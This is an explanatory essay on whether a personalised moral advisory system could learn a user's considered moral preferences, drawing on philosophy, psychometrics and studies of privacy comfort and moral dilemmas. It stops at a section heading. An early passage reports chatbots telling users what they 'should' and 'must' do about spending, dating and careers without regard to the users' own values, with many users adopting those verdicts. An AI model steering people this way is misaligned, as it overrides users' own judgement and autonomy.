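# Can a moral advisory system learn a person's considered moral preferences from questionnaires and personality tests?

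## What a personalised moral advisory system needs to know about its user

A personalised moral advisory system is software that gives a person moral advice, or acts for them, according to that person's own moral standards. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed such systems under names such as "artificial moral advisor" and "artificial ethics assistant". People disagree about what morality requires, so advice that suits one user will seem wrong to another. Most people also fail to live up to their own standards, and software might help them do better if it had a description of those standards. This stored description is the user's moral profile, which the system uses to predict the user's moral choices. Whether anyone can build an accurate profile from questionnaires and personality tests is an empirical question.

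General-purpose chatbots already give moral advice, often without using standards the user supplied. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes long conversations in which the AI told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating and careers, without referring them to their own values. Many of those users adopted its verdicts. A personalised advisor would instead base its verdicts on the user's values.

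### The artificial moral advisor

*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) introduces its proposal with two people who have the relevant values but lack time and information. (The ideal observer is an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and has no stake in the case.) One cares about the environment and wants to recycle an empty cup, but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin end up. The other cares about animals and chooses eggs at the supermarket by the picture on the box.

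The remedy is for the user to supply moral criteria and for the software to gather the facts, apply the criteria to the available options and return the option that fits best. The software would be faster than the user and more consistent, since the same criteria and facts always yield the same advice. Giubilini and Savulescu compare it with an app that finds restaurants. The app takes in information about the city, models it according to the customer's criteria and displays the places that qualify. These operations stay the same if the customer replaces "cheap and nearby" with "no meat from intensive farms". The advisor could also rank the remaining options by how far they meet the user's criteria.

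Even on this plan, the advice would partly reflect other people's moral judgments. Giubilini and Savulescu want programmers to build in "moral filters" that would stop the software from advising anyone to kill or steal. They also imagine ready-made versions for people who want, say, to be good Catholics but do not know which principles apply where. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (Kim and Ahn, 2026) still describes the proposal as the foundational one, though its own advisor runs on language models.

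The system needs only a one-line profile ("wants to recycle") to advise on the cup or the eggs, and all the difficulty lies in the facts. It needs to know more when a person's criteria conflict. A strict utilitarian judges acts only by how much good they do overall, so their advisor could simply calculate which option has the best expected results. Anyone else's advisor would need to know how much weight those results carry against, for instance, a religious duty, and few people could state such a weight. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that many people have no moral theory. For these people, the software would ask what they consider appropriate in various circumstances, store the answers and work out a set of rules. It might also learn from the choices of people with similar values. The software would then infer the user's criteria instead of being given them, and it could infer them wrongly.

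Advice can also change the moral views of the person who receives it. Giubilini and Savulescu give the case of a utilitarian whose advisor recommends giving half of his income to charity. He may decide to give a third instead, or reject utilitarianism as too demanding. They regard this as movement towards reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and judgements about cases have been adjusted until they fit together. But he could equally be lowering his standards because they have become expensive. Either way, he would enter different criteria after the advice than before it, and somebody has to decide which of them belong in the profile.

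### Flora's lunch

An example in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) shows more clearly what a profile is for. Flora is in a restaurant with friends, and they are talking about climate change, animal welfare and diet. She can order locally sourced roast beef, chicken that probably came from a factory farm, salmon, or vegan quinoa. She usually orders whatever sounds most appetising, but today she would like to do the right thing and doesn't know what that is.

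A user deciding what to eat might go wrong in three ways. She might act against her values, for instance by ordering a roast beef sandwich because it smells delicious, even though she has concluded that she ought to be a vegetarian. She might misapply her values, for instance by falsely believing that the local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon, or by feeling more for cows than for chickens although she considers this a bias. Or she might hold values that she would revise, for instance if hearing a friend describe factory farms led her to think that she has always weighted human welfare too heavily against that of animals.

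A profile helps most with misapplied values, and O'Neill and colleagues confine most of their chapter to that case. If the system has a correct record of what Flora cares about, it can add the facts she lacks and point out where her verdict on the chicken departs from her verdict on the cow. Sometimes the system needs little besides the profile. Suppose Flora visits her grandmother, who has lovingly grilled a chicken for her. Whether Flora should eat it depends on how much her grandmother's feelings matter to her, not on further facts about poultry farming, and the system may have a record that she regretted ignoring the cook's feelings on similar occasions.

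A profile of someone's values helps much less when they act against those values. Flora, who buys a beef sandwich against her own values, already knows what they are. A reminder might help her, or a list of restaurants where she would be less tempted. But Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue in *Rage against the authority machines* that merely telling people how to act does not make them better motivated, and that they need something to inspire them to act morally. Flora's behaviour is also misleading evidence of her values, because software that learned them from what she eats would record that she approves of eating beef.

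A description of Flora's present views cannot by itself show which of them she would revise after further thought, but it can give her something to think about. OʼNeill and colleagues describe a "moral psychologist" function, in which the system looks for the principles behind her judgements, shows her where they conflict and leaves her to decide whether she endorses them. But they also mention the danger that a person who deliberates with such a system may change less over the years than she would have alone. This could happen if a profile kept returning Flora's old answers to her as advice.

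### How software could learn a user's values

OʼNeill and colleagues list five routes, which the lunch can illustrate:

- Surveys. Flora states her priorities, marks the considerations that matter in a given situation, or judges a series of scenarios.
- Follow-up questions. The system finds a gap in its model of her and asks about it: she objects to factory-farmed chicken, but what about farmed fish?
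- Observed choices. The system records what she buys and orders and infers what she values.
- Comparison with other people. The system combines her choices with those of many others. If people who shop as she does mostly avoid veal, it assumes that she would too.
- Feedback on advice. Flora accepts, rejects or corrects recommendations, and the system adjusts its model accordingly.

In 2022 they called some of these "quite futuristic" and found no existing system that let users personalise advice by their moral values in any fine-grained way.

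These methods can produce different profiles of the same person. Judging by her lunch bills, Flora eats factory-farmed chicken without complaint, but a survey on the evening after that conversation might place her close to vegetarianism. Comparing her with similar people will fail where she differs from them, and on moral questions she may care a good deal about those differences. Feedback gives Flora the last word, but O'Neill and colleagues worry that users will adopt a view only because the system recommended it. If Flora does that, her agreement is no evidence that the profile was right.

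All five routes also produce information that other people would like. A landlord might want to know how a tenant regards property rights, or a man might want to know whether his fiancée secretly thinks occasional cheating is acceptable. More detail therefore makes a profile more useful but also increases the privacy risk.

OʼNeill and colleagues doubt that a user could ever adequately confirm that the system had understood her. Designers choose which options appear and in what order, companies may want to steer the result, and the software is too complex for her to inspect. Giubilini and Savulescu see an advantage in using an external device, because a person can judge it more easily than her own dispositions, but they admit that she would be judging it by criteria she had given it. If Flora's impression that the advice suits her is not enough, the claim that the system understands her needs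 the kind of test that psychologists apply to their own instruments.

### The vocabulary of measurement

*Psychometrics* (2020), a reference entry on the theory of psychological measurement, describes the usual steps. Researchers define what they want to measure, choose questions or observations that should indicate it, convert the results into scores, and then assess how precise and accurate the scores are.

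Trait scales and scenario questions matter most for moral profiles. A trait scale is a set of questionnaire items whose answers researchers add up to score a general tendency. If Flora rates ten statements about honesty from 1 to 5, her score is the total, between 10 and 50. A scenario question describes a concrete case and asks for a choice or a judgement. For example, it might ask Flora whether she would eat a chicken her grandmother had cooked if she had given up meat. The honesty score gives a little information about many situations, while the answer about the chicken covers only one, and someone still has to work out what it implies for others.

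Most of the evidence consists of correlations. A correlation (r) is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. To calculate the most common version, Pearson's r, one expresses each person's two scores as distances from the group's average on each measure, in units of the group's typical spread (the standard deviation), then multiplies the two and averages the products over everyone. Height and weight, for example, correlate positively, while test anxiety and exam marks should correlate negatively.

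Reliability is how far a measure gives consistent scores, either across its items or across occasions. *Reliability and Validity of Measurement*, a chapter in an open psychology textbook, uses the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale as its example. When several university students filled it in twice, a week apart, the two sets of scores correlated at +0.95, and their scores on the odd-numbered items correlated at +0.88 with those on the even-numbered ones. Psychologists generally count +0.80 as good for either kind of consistency. A low correlation across occasions does not always mean the measure is poor, since some things, such as mood, change from week to week. If Flora answers the chicken question differently a week later, it is hard to tell whether the wording was unclear or she thought about it and changed her mind.

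Consistent scores can still be useless. The textbook gives the example of a psychologist who measures self-esteem by holding a ruler to people's index fingers. The readings hardly vary from week to week, but they have nothing to do with self-esteem. A measure therefore also needs predictive validity, which is how well its scores forecast something measured separately, usually later. People who score high on a questionnaire about physical risk-taking should have more speeding tickets and broken bones. If an honesty scale has predictive validity, people who score high on it in March should be more likely in June to hand back the extra change when a cashier makes a mistake.

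A score's predictive power can be measured by the variance it explains, which is the share of the differences between people that it accounts for. *Artificial or intelligent?*, an article on selecting medical students, gives the example of aptitude-test scores and later performance at medical school. In an invented example, five people give £0, £10, £20, £30 and £40 to charity. Guessing the average, £20, for each of them produces squared errors that add up to 1,000. A profile that yields the guesses £10, £10, £20, £30 and £30 reduces that total to 200, so it explains 80 per cent of the variance. When one score predicts one outcome along a straight line, the variance explained is the square of the correlation. Correlations therefore sound more impressive than they are, since a correlation of 0.3 explains only 9 per cent of the variance.

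Even a high figure may be misleading if it comes from the same data that researchers used to build the model. *Description, prediction and causation* describes a demonstration in which a researcher generated 100 cases with random values on 51 unrelated variables, then used 50 of the variables to predict the last. The model appeared to explain 60 per cent of the variance, although the true figure was zero. It had so many predictors that it could fit chance patterns in those 100 cases, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

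The protection is to test the model on cases that weren't used to build it. With Flora, one might build the profile from forty of her scenario answers and see how many of another ten it gets right. Cao, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences*, insist that the held-back cases must not influence any part of the model, including the choice of questions. They would not call a result a "prediction" without such a test, though much published work does. They also warn that even a highly statistically significant difference between groups may be of little help in sorting individuals, and an advisor deals with individuals. If vegetarians scored higher on average than meat-eaters on some compassion scale, Flora's system would learn rather little about Flora from that.

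A claim that a system knows a user's moral preferences depends on five things: a target, a measurement, a profile, a prediction and a check. The target is whatever the profile is meant to predict, which might be what the user would favour after adequate information, time and reflection, what they can do without unease, or what they will actually order in a restaurant. The measurement collects the user's answers, scores or recorded choices. Someone then builds the profile from these by adding up items, estimating weights or training a model. The profile is used to make a prediction about a case the user has not yet answered. The check compares that prediction with a separate measure of the same target. If the system claims to predict what the user would favour after reflection, their restaurant bills cannot show whether it is right.

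## Three things a profile might predict: considered preference, comfort and past behaviour

Flora might favour one course of action after thinking about it, feel comfortable with another, and have often chosen a third in the past. Whoever builds her profile has to decide which of these it should predict, because each requires a different question.

Considered preference is what a person would favour after adequate information, time and reflection. The question that comes closest to measuring it is "What should you do, after thinking it over?" The answer measures it only if she has had the facts and thought them through; otherwise she is guessing what she would conclude.

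Comfort is how little unease a person feels about doing or permitting something, whether or not she thinks it best. Researchers ask "How comfortable would you be?" and offer a scale from "very comfortable" to "very uncomfortable".

Past behaviour is what the person did in earlier cases, according to records or her own report. The question to ask is "How often have you done this?", but the answer means little without the number of opportunities. Two lies in two opportunities suggest a habit, while two in twenty may have been lapses.

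Moral questionnaires often also include the question "What would you do?" The answer is a person's prediction of her own conduct, which differs from all three. An honest person who knows her weaknesses may predict that she will do something she disapproves of, would feel bad about and has never done before.

### A misleading reference

Suppose Flora used to manage a shop where her friend Marek worked. He is now applying to manage another shop, and he asks her to write that he ran hers for a year. In fact, he stood in for her for three weeks.

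| Question | Flora's answer | Where the answer matters |
|---|---|---|
| What should you do, after thinking it over? | Write an honest reference that praises his three weeks in charge | Giving her advice, and choosing what to do on her behalf |
| How comfortable would you be writing what he wants? | Fairly comfortable, since everyone in the trade exaggerates | Acting on her behalf, as a sign of when to ask her first |
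| How often have you written a reference like that? | Both times a friend asked | Forecasting what she will do |
| What would you do if he rang tonight? | Write that he "helped to run" the branch for a year | Forecasting, alongside her record |

If Flora wants advice by her own standards, the system needs to predict her considered preference. It wouldn't help her to hear that she usually exaggerates for friends and doesn't mind it much, even if that were accurate.

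A system that sends letters in her name should aim at the same target, but it must also consider her comfort. Flora thinks she ought to send the honest reference, yet she may dread Marek's reaction, and she would not want her software to disappoint him without her knowledge. Unease is therefore a good reason for the system to check with her, but it should not treat her comfort as a good reason to go ahead, since she is fairly comfortable with the lie.

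Marek, however, wants to know what Flora's letter will say, and the best evidence for that is her record and her own prediction of what she will write. A system trained on her old references might predict the letter very well for Marek but still give Flora bad advice about what to write.

### The ideal observer and reflective equilibrium

The phrase "after thinking it over" is vague, and philosophers have tried to say what the thinking should involve. Roderick Firth's ideal observer, from 1952, is the most demanding version. As Giubilini and Savulescu describe it, this observer is all-knowing, can picture and use all the non-moral facts at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. On this theory, the misleading reference is wrong roughly because such an observer would disapprove of it. Critics soon objected that no human being fits this description.

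Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor is consistent and detached, like Firth's observer, but its verdicts are not meant to hold for everyone. Firth could not let his observer pick out the morally relevant facts, because he was trying to define morality and his definition would have been circular. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor has to pick them out, and it uses the user's values to do so. Firth's observer would therefore give the same verdict on Marek's letter whoever was writing it, while a personalised advisor might tell Flora to be honest and tell another user, who ranks loyalty to friends above candour, to write what Marek wants.

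John Rawls asked for less in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He starts from a person's considered judgements, the ones she makes confidently and in conditions that favour good judgement. He excludes judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Flora's decision wouldn't qualify if she made it at midnight with Marek in tears on the phone, or if she wanted him to move to another town.

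She then looks for principles that would explain her considered judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever seems weaker. Rawls calls the state in which her principles and judgements fit together reflective equilibrium. Flora may think that exaggerating for a friend is harmless, but also that an estate agent wronged her by hiding the damp in her flat. The principle behind her complaint is that one should not deceive people who rely on one's word, and her letter breaks it too. If she fits together only the judgements and principles she already has, she reaches narrow reflective equilibrium. To reach wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival moral theories and the arguments for them. Giubilini and Savulescu hope their advisor would help people reach both.

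The outcome is hard for a system to predict because Flora could restore the fit in more than one way. She could stop exaggerating, or she could decide that the principle covers sellers and not friends. The procedure doesn't guarantee that she would make the same choice on two occasions, or after hearing the arguments in a different order.

### What a better-informed self would want for her

Another tradition starts from desires. Loeb (1995) traces it to the intuitions that nothing could be valuable to a person if it had no connection with what moves her, and that her motives improve when she understands the facts. A thirsty man may want to drink from a glass of bleach because he thinks it holds water. What he would want if he knew the facts seems a more reliable guide to his good than what he wants now.

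*Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that crazy88 co-wrote, traces this idea from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 to John Harsanyi. In 1982, Harsanyi defined a person's rational wants as the preferences he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. That is close to the definition of considered preference, but oddly, it can leave out things a person has good reason to do. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but his fully informed counterpart has no wish to because he already knows.

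Peter Railton's 1986 account avoids this by making the informed self an adviser. For Railton, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. The informed filmgoer doesn't need the timetable, but he would want his uninformed self to consult it. Rosati (1995) named such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

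In the 1990s, Michael Smith applied the same structure to reasons for action, using an example from Gary Watson. A squash player has lost badly and wants to hit his opponent with the racket. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But he is furious, and if he gets that close he will lash out. His rational self would therefore want him to smile and leave the court.

The difference matters for Flora's letter. The idealised Flora remembers exactly what Marek did in his three weeks, so she would just write the letter. But she would want the real Flora, who has forgotten, to look at the old rota first. The idealised Flora might also ring Marek and calmly explain why she won't mention a year. Because the real Flora gives in on the telephone, her idealised self would want her to answer by email. Software that predicted what the idealised Flora would do, and recommended that,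 would advise the real Flora to ring him.

Railton's definition concerns what is good for a person, which may differ from what she thinks is morally right, so using it for moral advice stretches it. Smith's account applies more directly to morality, but he also argued that fully rational people would all converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. If he is right, Flora's perfectly considered preferences would match everyone else's, and she would need a personal profile only because people's actual reflection is so far from perfect.

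### Can full information settle the matter?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. Part of his case is that a person's outlook changes over the years, so she has many informed selves. A fully informed Flora aged thirty might tell her to help Marek, while one aged sixty might tell her not to. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining them requires deciding how much weight each gets. Anyone who claims that these selves would agree has to show that they would.

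Sobel also doubts that anybody could acquire the information. He holds that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may leave her unable to live another without prejudice. Someone raised in a strict religious community could not experience a secular life as someone who had known nothing else would. The best remedy Sobel can find is amnesia, with the idealised self forgetting each life before living the next and recovering all the memories at the end. But remembering a life after living a hundred others may be unlike living it, so her final verdict could still be wrong. The process might also drive her mad. If she stayed sane, she might find her ordinary self so limited that she thought that self better off dead, much as someone might judge his own life after a severe brain injury.

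crazy88's essay answers the problem of many selves with a parliament, an idea it adapts from Nick Bostrom. One simulates versions of the person that have developed along different paths, then lets them vote and bargain over what she should do. Because each member lives only one life, nobody needs amnesia. The essay concedes that no member could then compare all the lives, and that a careless selection might fill the seats with the insane. One reader asked in the comments why a vote should settle conflicts within a person when hardly anyone thinks that it settles how to compare the well-being of different people.

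Others question whether living a life is the best way to judge it. A comment under *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV* argues that a heroin addict's belief that the drug is a wonderful idea is no reason to supply it. In *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument, Gwern says that most of the argument depends on the premise that the idealised judge must never err. Without that premise, a judge who compares lives roughly and sometimes gets one wrong may be good enough. Gwern cites Stephen Campbell, who points out that people rank ice-cream flavours imprecisely and that this does them no harm.

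This reply suits a moral advisory system better than a theory of value, because a designer needs only a usable estimate in the cases the user brings, while a philosopher who defines a person's good as her informed self's advice needs that advice to exist in every case. Gwern also quotes Mark Murphy's suggestion that a theory with a more modest information requirement might escape Sobel's criticisms. Considered preference, as defined here, has a more modest requirement. Flora needs *adequate* information about a reference, such as what Marek did, what the job involves and who else might lose it, but she doesn't need to have experienced other lives, such as a nun's.

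The modest version still has a problem, because somebody must decide what information is adequate. Flora might hold firm when she learns that the employer checks references, but waver when she learns that Marek is three months behind with his rent. If two reasonable selections of facts lead her to opposite conclusions, the profile has no single considered preference to predict. The system would do better to tell her that her answer depends on how much his debts should count.

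Rosati's main objection concerns authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review, she holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. It is not obvious why Flora should care what a vastly better-informed being would want for her. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related remark that the limitations these theories remove help shape our capacity to value things as we do. Flora may prize loyalty partly because she has few friends and could not easily replace one. A self without such limits might regard Marek as one acquaintance among thousands.

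Rosati adds that full-information accounts identify a person with her present motives, even though her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. If Flora wants to become someone who tells friends the truth, that wish belongs among the motives from which the idealisation starts. A questionnaire could include a direct question about the wish, but a record of her conduct would probably not show it.

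David Enoch, whom a reader quotes in the comments under *Against utilitarianism*, questions why we should idealise people's attitudes at all. We keep a watch's battery charged because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to replace the battery. Similarly, if Flora's attitudes *make* something right by her standards, it is unclear why her attitudes after reflection should count for more than those she has now. James Griffin would avoid the problem. Shemmer (2011) reports in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that Griffin thinks it is reasonable to desire only what is desirable, valuable or good. On his view, reflection helps people find something that was already there. Flora asked for advice because she didn't trust her first reaction. That is enough to justify predicting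 her later one without taking a side on this question, at least for users who share her attitude.

The prediction is also difficult to check because a person's moral preferences could depend on what they chose. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who will prefer being single if he marries and prefer being married if he stays single. Similarly, if Flora wrote the misleading letter, she might come to think such letters harmless, and if she refused, she might come to think them disgraceful. Her view a month later would then partly reflect what she did, so it could not be used to determine what she should have done.

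### How well comfort can be measured and predicted

Asking people how comfortable they are is much easier, and privacy researchers have done so on a large scale. *Privacy Expectations and Preferences in an IoT World* (Emami-Naeini, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 1,007 people in the United States about connected devices such as cameras, thermostats and smart watches. Each participant read 14 short scenarios from a pool of 380. In one scenario, a smart watch tracks the wearer's position at work and shares it with the manufacturer to plan escape routes, and the manufacturer keeps the data until the wearer leaves for the day. Participants rated how they would feel about the data collection on a five-point scale from "very comfortable" to "very uncomfortable". A separate question was "If you had the choice, would you allow or deny this data collection?"

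Comfort varied widely with the situation. Forty-five per cent of answers about fingerprints, faces and irises were "very uncomfortable", compared with 11 per cent for sensors that detect only whether somebody is present. People were less comfortable when the device was in their own home or shared the data, and more comfortable when they thought they would benefit.

The researchers then trained software to predict individual answers. It learned from the other participants' responses and from three of the person's own, and had to predict the remaining ten or eleven. Over 50 randomly chosen participants it predicted comfort correctly 81 per cent of the time, while always guessing the commonest answer was right 72 per cent of the time. Both figures count any prediction as correct when the participant had chosen the neutral midpoint. Without the neutral answers they fall to 78 and 68 per cent.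 On those scenarios, when the software predicted that someone would be comfortable, it was right only about 55 per cent of the time. (The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of "up to 86%", higher than any accuracy in its results tables.)

The software did better on the decision to allow or deny, predicting 79 per cent of answers correctly. Always guessing the most common answer would have been correct 53 per cent of the time. The software avoided more than half of the errors from guessing this way, compared with about 30 per cent for non-neutral comfort ratings.

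These results are encouraging for building a profile from a few scenario questions, but they show less about individuals than they seem to. Every version of the software had the three personal answers, so it's unclear how much those answers added to what it had learned about people in general. The software also based its predictions on whether the participant thought this use of the data would benefit her and whether she thought data was already used this way. A working system would have to ask her both questions about each new case, or guess her answers.

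Emami-Naeini and colleagues conclude that someone who is comfortable with a device will not necessarily allow it. Their evidence is indirect. The combination of data type and location best explained decisions to allow or deny but did not help explain comfort. The warning still applies to Flora. Even if she could write Marek's letter without unease, she might not agree to a system sending one.

Comfort may also come from habit. Participants who believed that a kind of data collection already happens were more comfortable with it, especially when it involved video. They may have encountered such cameras without coming to harm, which is a reasonable ground for comfort, or they may have stopped noticing them. They may also have seen no point in minding something they could not prevent, in which case a rating of "comfortable" would reflect resignation. The survey cannot separate these explanations.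 Several participants did say that they wanted ways to control their data but would probably never use them.

Attitudes to privacy are also hard to interpret in more recent studies. In *Privacy in the Age of the Internet of Things*, Delicado, Rosales and colleagues (2025) found that people who use connected devices at home are ambivalent about data collection. Masur and Ranzini repeated three well-known studies of social network sites and could not reproduce the expected finding that people who worry more about privacy disclose less about themselves; in their data, those people disclosed more.

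Moral comfort is open to the same doubts. Flora may feel comfortable exaggerating references because she has spent ten years in a trade where everyone does it. If she moved to a hospital, where a false reference could put patients at risk, she might still feel comfortable writing them for months after concluding that the practice was wrong. Unease can mislead too, since she would feel uneasy telling Marek no, even though she thinks she should.

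### What earlier choices reveal

Economists have long inferred preferences from people's choices. According to the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, someone who chooses A when she could have had B reveals that she prefers A to B. If her preferences are stable, the theory also requires that she not choose B on another occasion when A is available. An observer can then rank her options without asking her anything, so he doesn't have to worry that she is flattering herself.

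On this method, Flora's two misleading references reveal that she prefers pleasing a friend to telling an employer the truth. The inference to her values works only if she was free to write something else, knew what she was writing, and chose what she thought best. Any of these conditions might fail:

- Constraint. The owner of the shop may have told her to get rid of the employee by praising him, and she could not afford to lose her job.
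- Ignorance. She may have believed the friend's account of his own achievements.
- Weakness of will. She may have thought the letter wrong and written it because he was standing beside her desk.

The file contains the same letter in all of these cases. More letters would help predict her behaviour, since she would probably give in again under similar pressure. But if the same weakness produced them all, a long series is no better evidence of her values than a short one.

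The comment about heroin comes from a longer proposal for inferring values from conduct. One builds a model that predicts a person's decisions, separates her values from her beliefs, replaces the beliefs with true ones, and runs the model again. The model then predicts that the thirsty man who reached for the bleach will take the water. This corrects for ignorance if one can separate values from beliefs, though an accurate model of a human being would, according to the comment, be very messy. It doesn't help in the case of the friend beside the desk, because Flora's beliefs were true on that occasion and the model would still predict that she writes the same letter. To remove her weakness as well, one must already know which of her motives is the weakness and which is the value.

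Flora may even have acted on her judgement at the time. *Dynamic complexity of moral motivation* discusses an older experiment in which 57 per cent of participants did not help a person in distress, although 72 per cent said in an interview afterwards that helping was right. This is usually taken to show that many of them failed to act on their judgement. The article proposes instead that those who walked past judged at that moment that they should not help, and judged differently in the interview. On this view, Flora may have sincerely thought the letter acceptable while Marek's predecessor was waiting for it. Her conduct would then be good evidence of a judgement, but one made under the conditions that Rawls would exclude.

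### "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you do it?"

Many studies of moral psychology describe a dilemma and ask for an immediate answer, rather than using records of past behaviour or allowing long reflection. The answer is sometimes a judgement and sometimes a choice. If people answered both kinds of question the same way, a designer could combine the results.

Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, tested this with 240 students. Each student read 15 dilemmas in which harming one person or a few would benefit a larger number, and nine problems with no moral content, such as whether to repair a television or buy a new one for the same price. After each case, they answered yes or no to "Is it acceptable to...?" and then to "Would you...?" On the non-moral problems, the results were the same for both questions. On the moral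 dilemmas, students judged the harm acceptable 43 per cent of the time and said they would cause it 51 per cent of the time.

The direction of the gap is surprising, because one might expect people to approve of hard choices that they could not bring themselves to make. Students did answer this way when the potential victim was a parent, child or sibling, finding the sacrifice acceptable in 38 per cent of cases and saying they would carry it out in 30 per cent. When the victim was a stranger, they found it acceptable in 50 per cent of cases and would carry it out in 58 per cent. (The captions of the paper's two results tables seem to have been swapped, so these figures follow the letters that identify each version.) Closeness to the victim therefore affected both answers, but it affected the choice much more. Raising the number of people who would benefit changed both answers equally.

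Only one half of this result shows that students were inconsistent. "Acceptable" means permissible, and a person can think an act permissible without wanting to do it. Someone who thinks it acceptable to sacrifice a brother to save five others, but would not do it, has not contradicted herself. But someone who says she would make a sacrifice she calls unacceptable expects to violate her own standards. In the cases with strangers, at least 8 per cent of the answers must have been of this second kind. The true share could be larger, because any students who called the sacrifice acceptable but said they would not make it would cancel out some of these answers.

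Tassy and colleagues suggest that people judge from an impersonal standpoint but choose from their own, giving more weight to the consequences for themselves. Their data fit this idea but do not test it, and the team has no settled explanation for why choices about strangers favour the greater number. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* found a similar pattern for a different influence, the plausibility of the action described. Participants were more willing to choose a sacrifice in a triage dilemma when the action was plausible, but the researchers detected no such effect on moral judgements.

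So "would you" answers respond to features of a case that hardly alter people's verdicts on it. If Flora's sister had applied for the same job as Marek, Flora's forecast about his letter might change completely while her opinion of misleading references stayed nearly the same. A profile that mixed the two wordings would record this as a change in her values. The "acceptable" wording alone would not capture her considered preference either, since she may find several replies to Marek acceptable and still think one of them best. Her forecast may also be wrong. *Virtual Morality* observes that people often act differently from how they say they will, so even answers to "What would you do?" need checking against conduct.

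## What moral questionnaires and personality tests measure, and how precisely

Most published questionnaires about morality present general statements, rather than cases like Marek's letter, and ask how far the respondent agrees. Some statements concern what people ought to do. Flora's agreement with these is evidence of what she thinks right, though she answers in seconds and may not have thought the matter over. Others concern what she is like, and her answers to these are better evidence of her past behaviour than of what she thinks right. None of the instruments described here measures how comfortable she would be with a particular act.

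### Statements about right and wrong

The Ethics Position Questionnaire measures idealism, the conviction that one should avoid harming others, and relativism, the doubt that any moral rule holds everywhere. One idealism item states that people should make sure they never deliberately harm anyone, however slightly. A relativism item states that what is ethical differs between situations and societies. O'Boyle and Forsyth (2021), in *Individual differences in ethics positions*, cut the questionnaire from 20 items to ten, five for each scale. Respondents rate their agreement with each item from 1 to 5, and their score on each scale is the average of its five ratings.

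O'Boyle and Forsyth also sort people into four types by whether they score above or below the median on each scale. In a sample of more than 10,000 volunteers, the medians were 3.6 for idealism and 3.1 for relativism. If Flora scored 3.8 and 2.6, she would be an "absolutist", who wants to prevent harm and believes in firm rules. If she lowered two of her idealism answers by one point each, she would become an "exceptionist", who accepts rules but allows exceptions when the benefits are large enough.

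O'Boyle and Forsyth acknowledge that statisticians advise against splitting scores in this way. In defence of the four types, they report that a cluster analysis, a method for finding natural groups in data, put 89 per cent of people in the same type as the split did. But both methods sorted people by the same two scores, so this agreement is weak evidence that four natural types exist.

The shortened questionnaire also contains nothing about lying, which is what Marek is asking Flora to do. Two of the original relativism items were about lying, but O'Boyle and Forsyth dropped them because earlier studies had found that they grouped separately from the other relativism items. Dropping them makes relativism easier to measure.

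The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has nine statements, rated from 1 to 7. Five measure "impartial beneficence", the view that everyone's welfare matters equally. One of these is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to somebody who needs it, since we can be healthy with one. The other four measure acceptance of "instrumental harm". One of these is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it is the way to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* (Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2025) reports almost no correlation between the two scores (r = 0.04) among 378 German speakers.

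*Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, the paper that introduced the scale, explains why the scale needs two scores. Someone may agree to sacrifice one person for several because she cares about the greater number, or because she doesn't care much about the victim. Earlier studies had linked such answers to psychopathic traits and to egoism. The paper also cites research in which willingness to sacrifice a person was unrelated to approval of lying for a better outcome. A high score for instrumental harm would therefore be a poor guide to Flora's views on references.

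The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers five areas of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In the first part, people rate how relevant certain considerations, such as whether someone was cruel, are when they decide whether something is wrong. In the second, they rate their agreement with statements, such as that people should stand by relatives who have done wrong. Researchers add up or average the answers for each area. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) quotes an item about being proud of one's country's history, which is closer to a feeling than a principle.

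A 36-item revision published in 2023 divides fairness into equality and proportionality, roughly the difference between giving everyone the same and giving people what they have earned. *The immorality of too much money* used it in 20 nations, asking people to rate each item from "Does not describe me at all" to "Describes me extremely well". Respondents now report how well a moral attitude describes them, but they are still reporting what they endorse, not what they have done.

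Shalom Schwartz's surveys cover values more broadly, including pleasure, power and security as well as benevolence. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate items, such as willingness to pardon others, as guides in their lives. Ratings run from 0 to 7 (supreme importance), with −1 for items they oppose. Averaging the item ratings gives a score for each of ten values, a list that Schwartz and colleagues later extended to 19. His Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people by what matters to them and asks respondents how similar they are to each person.

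### Statements about oneself

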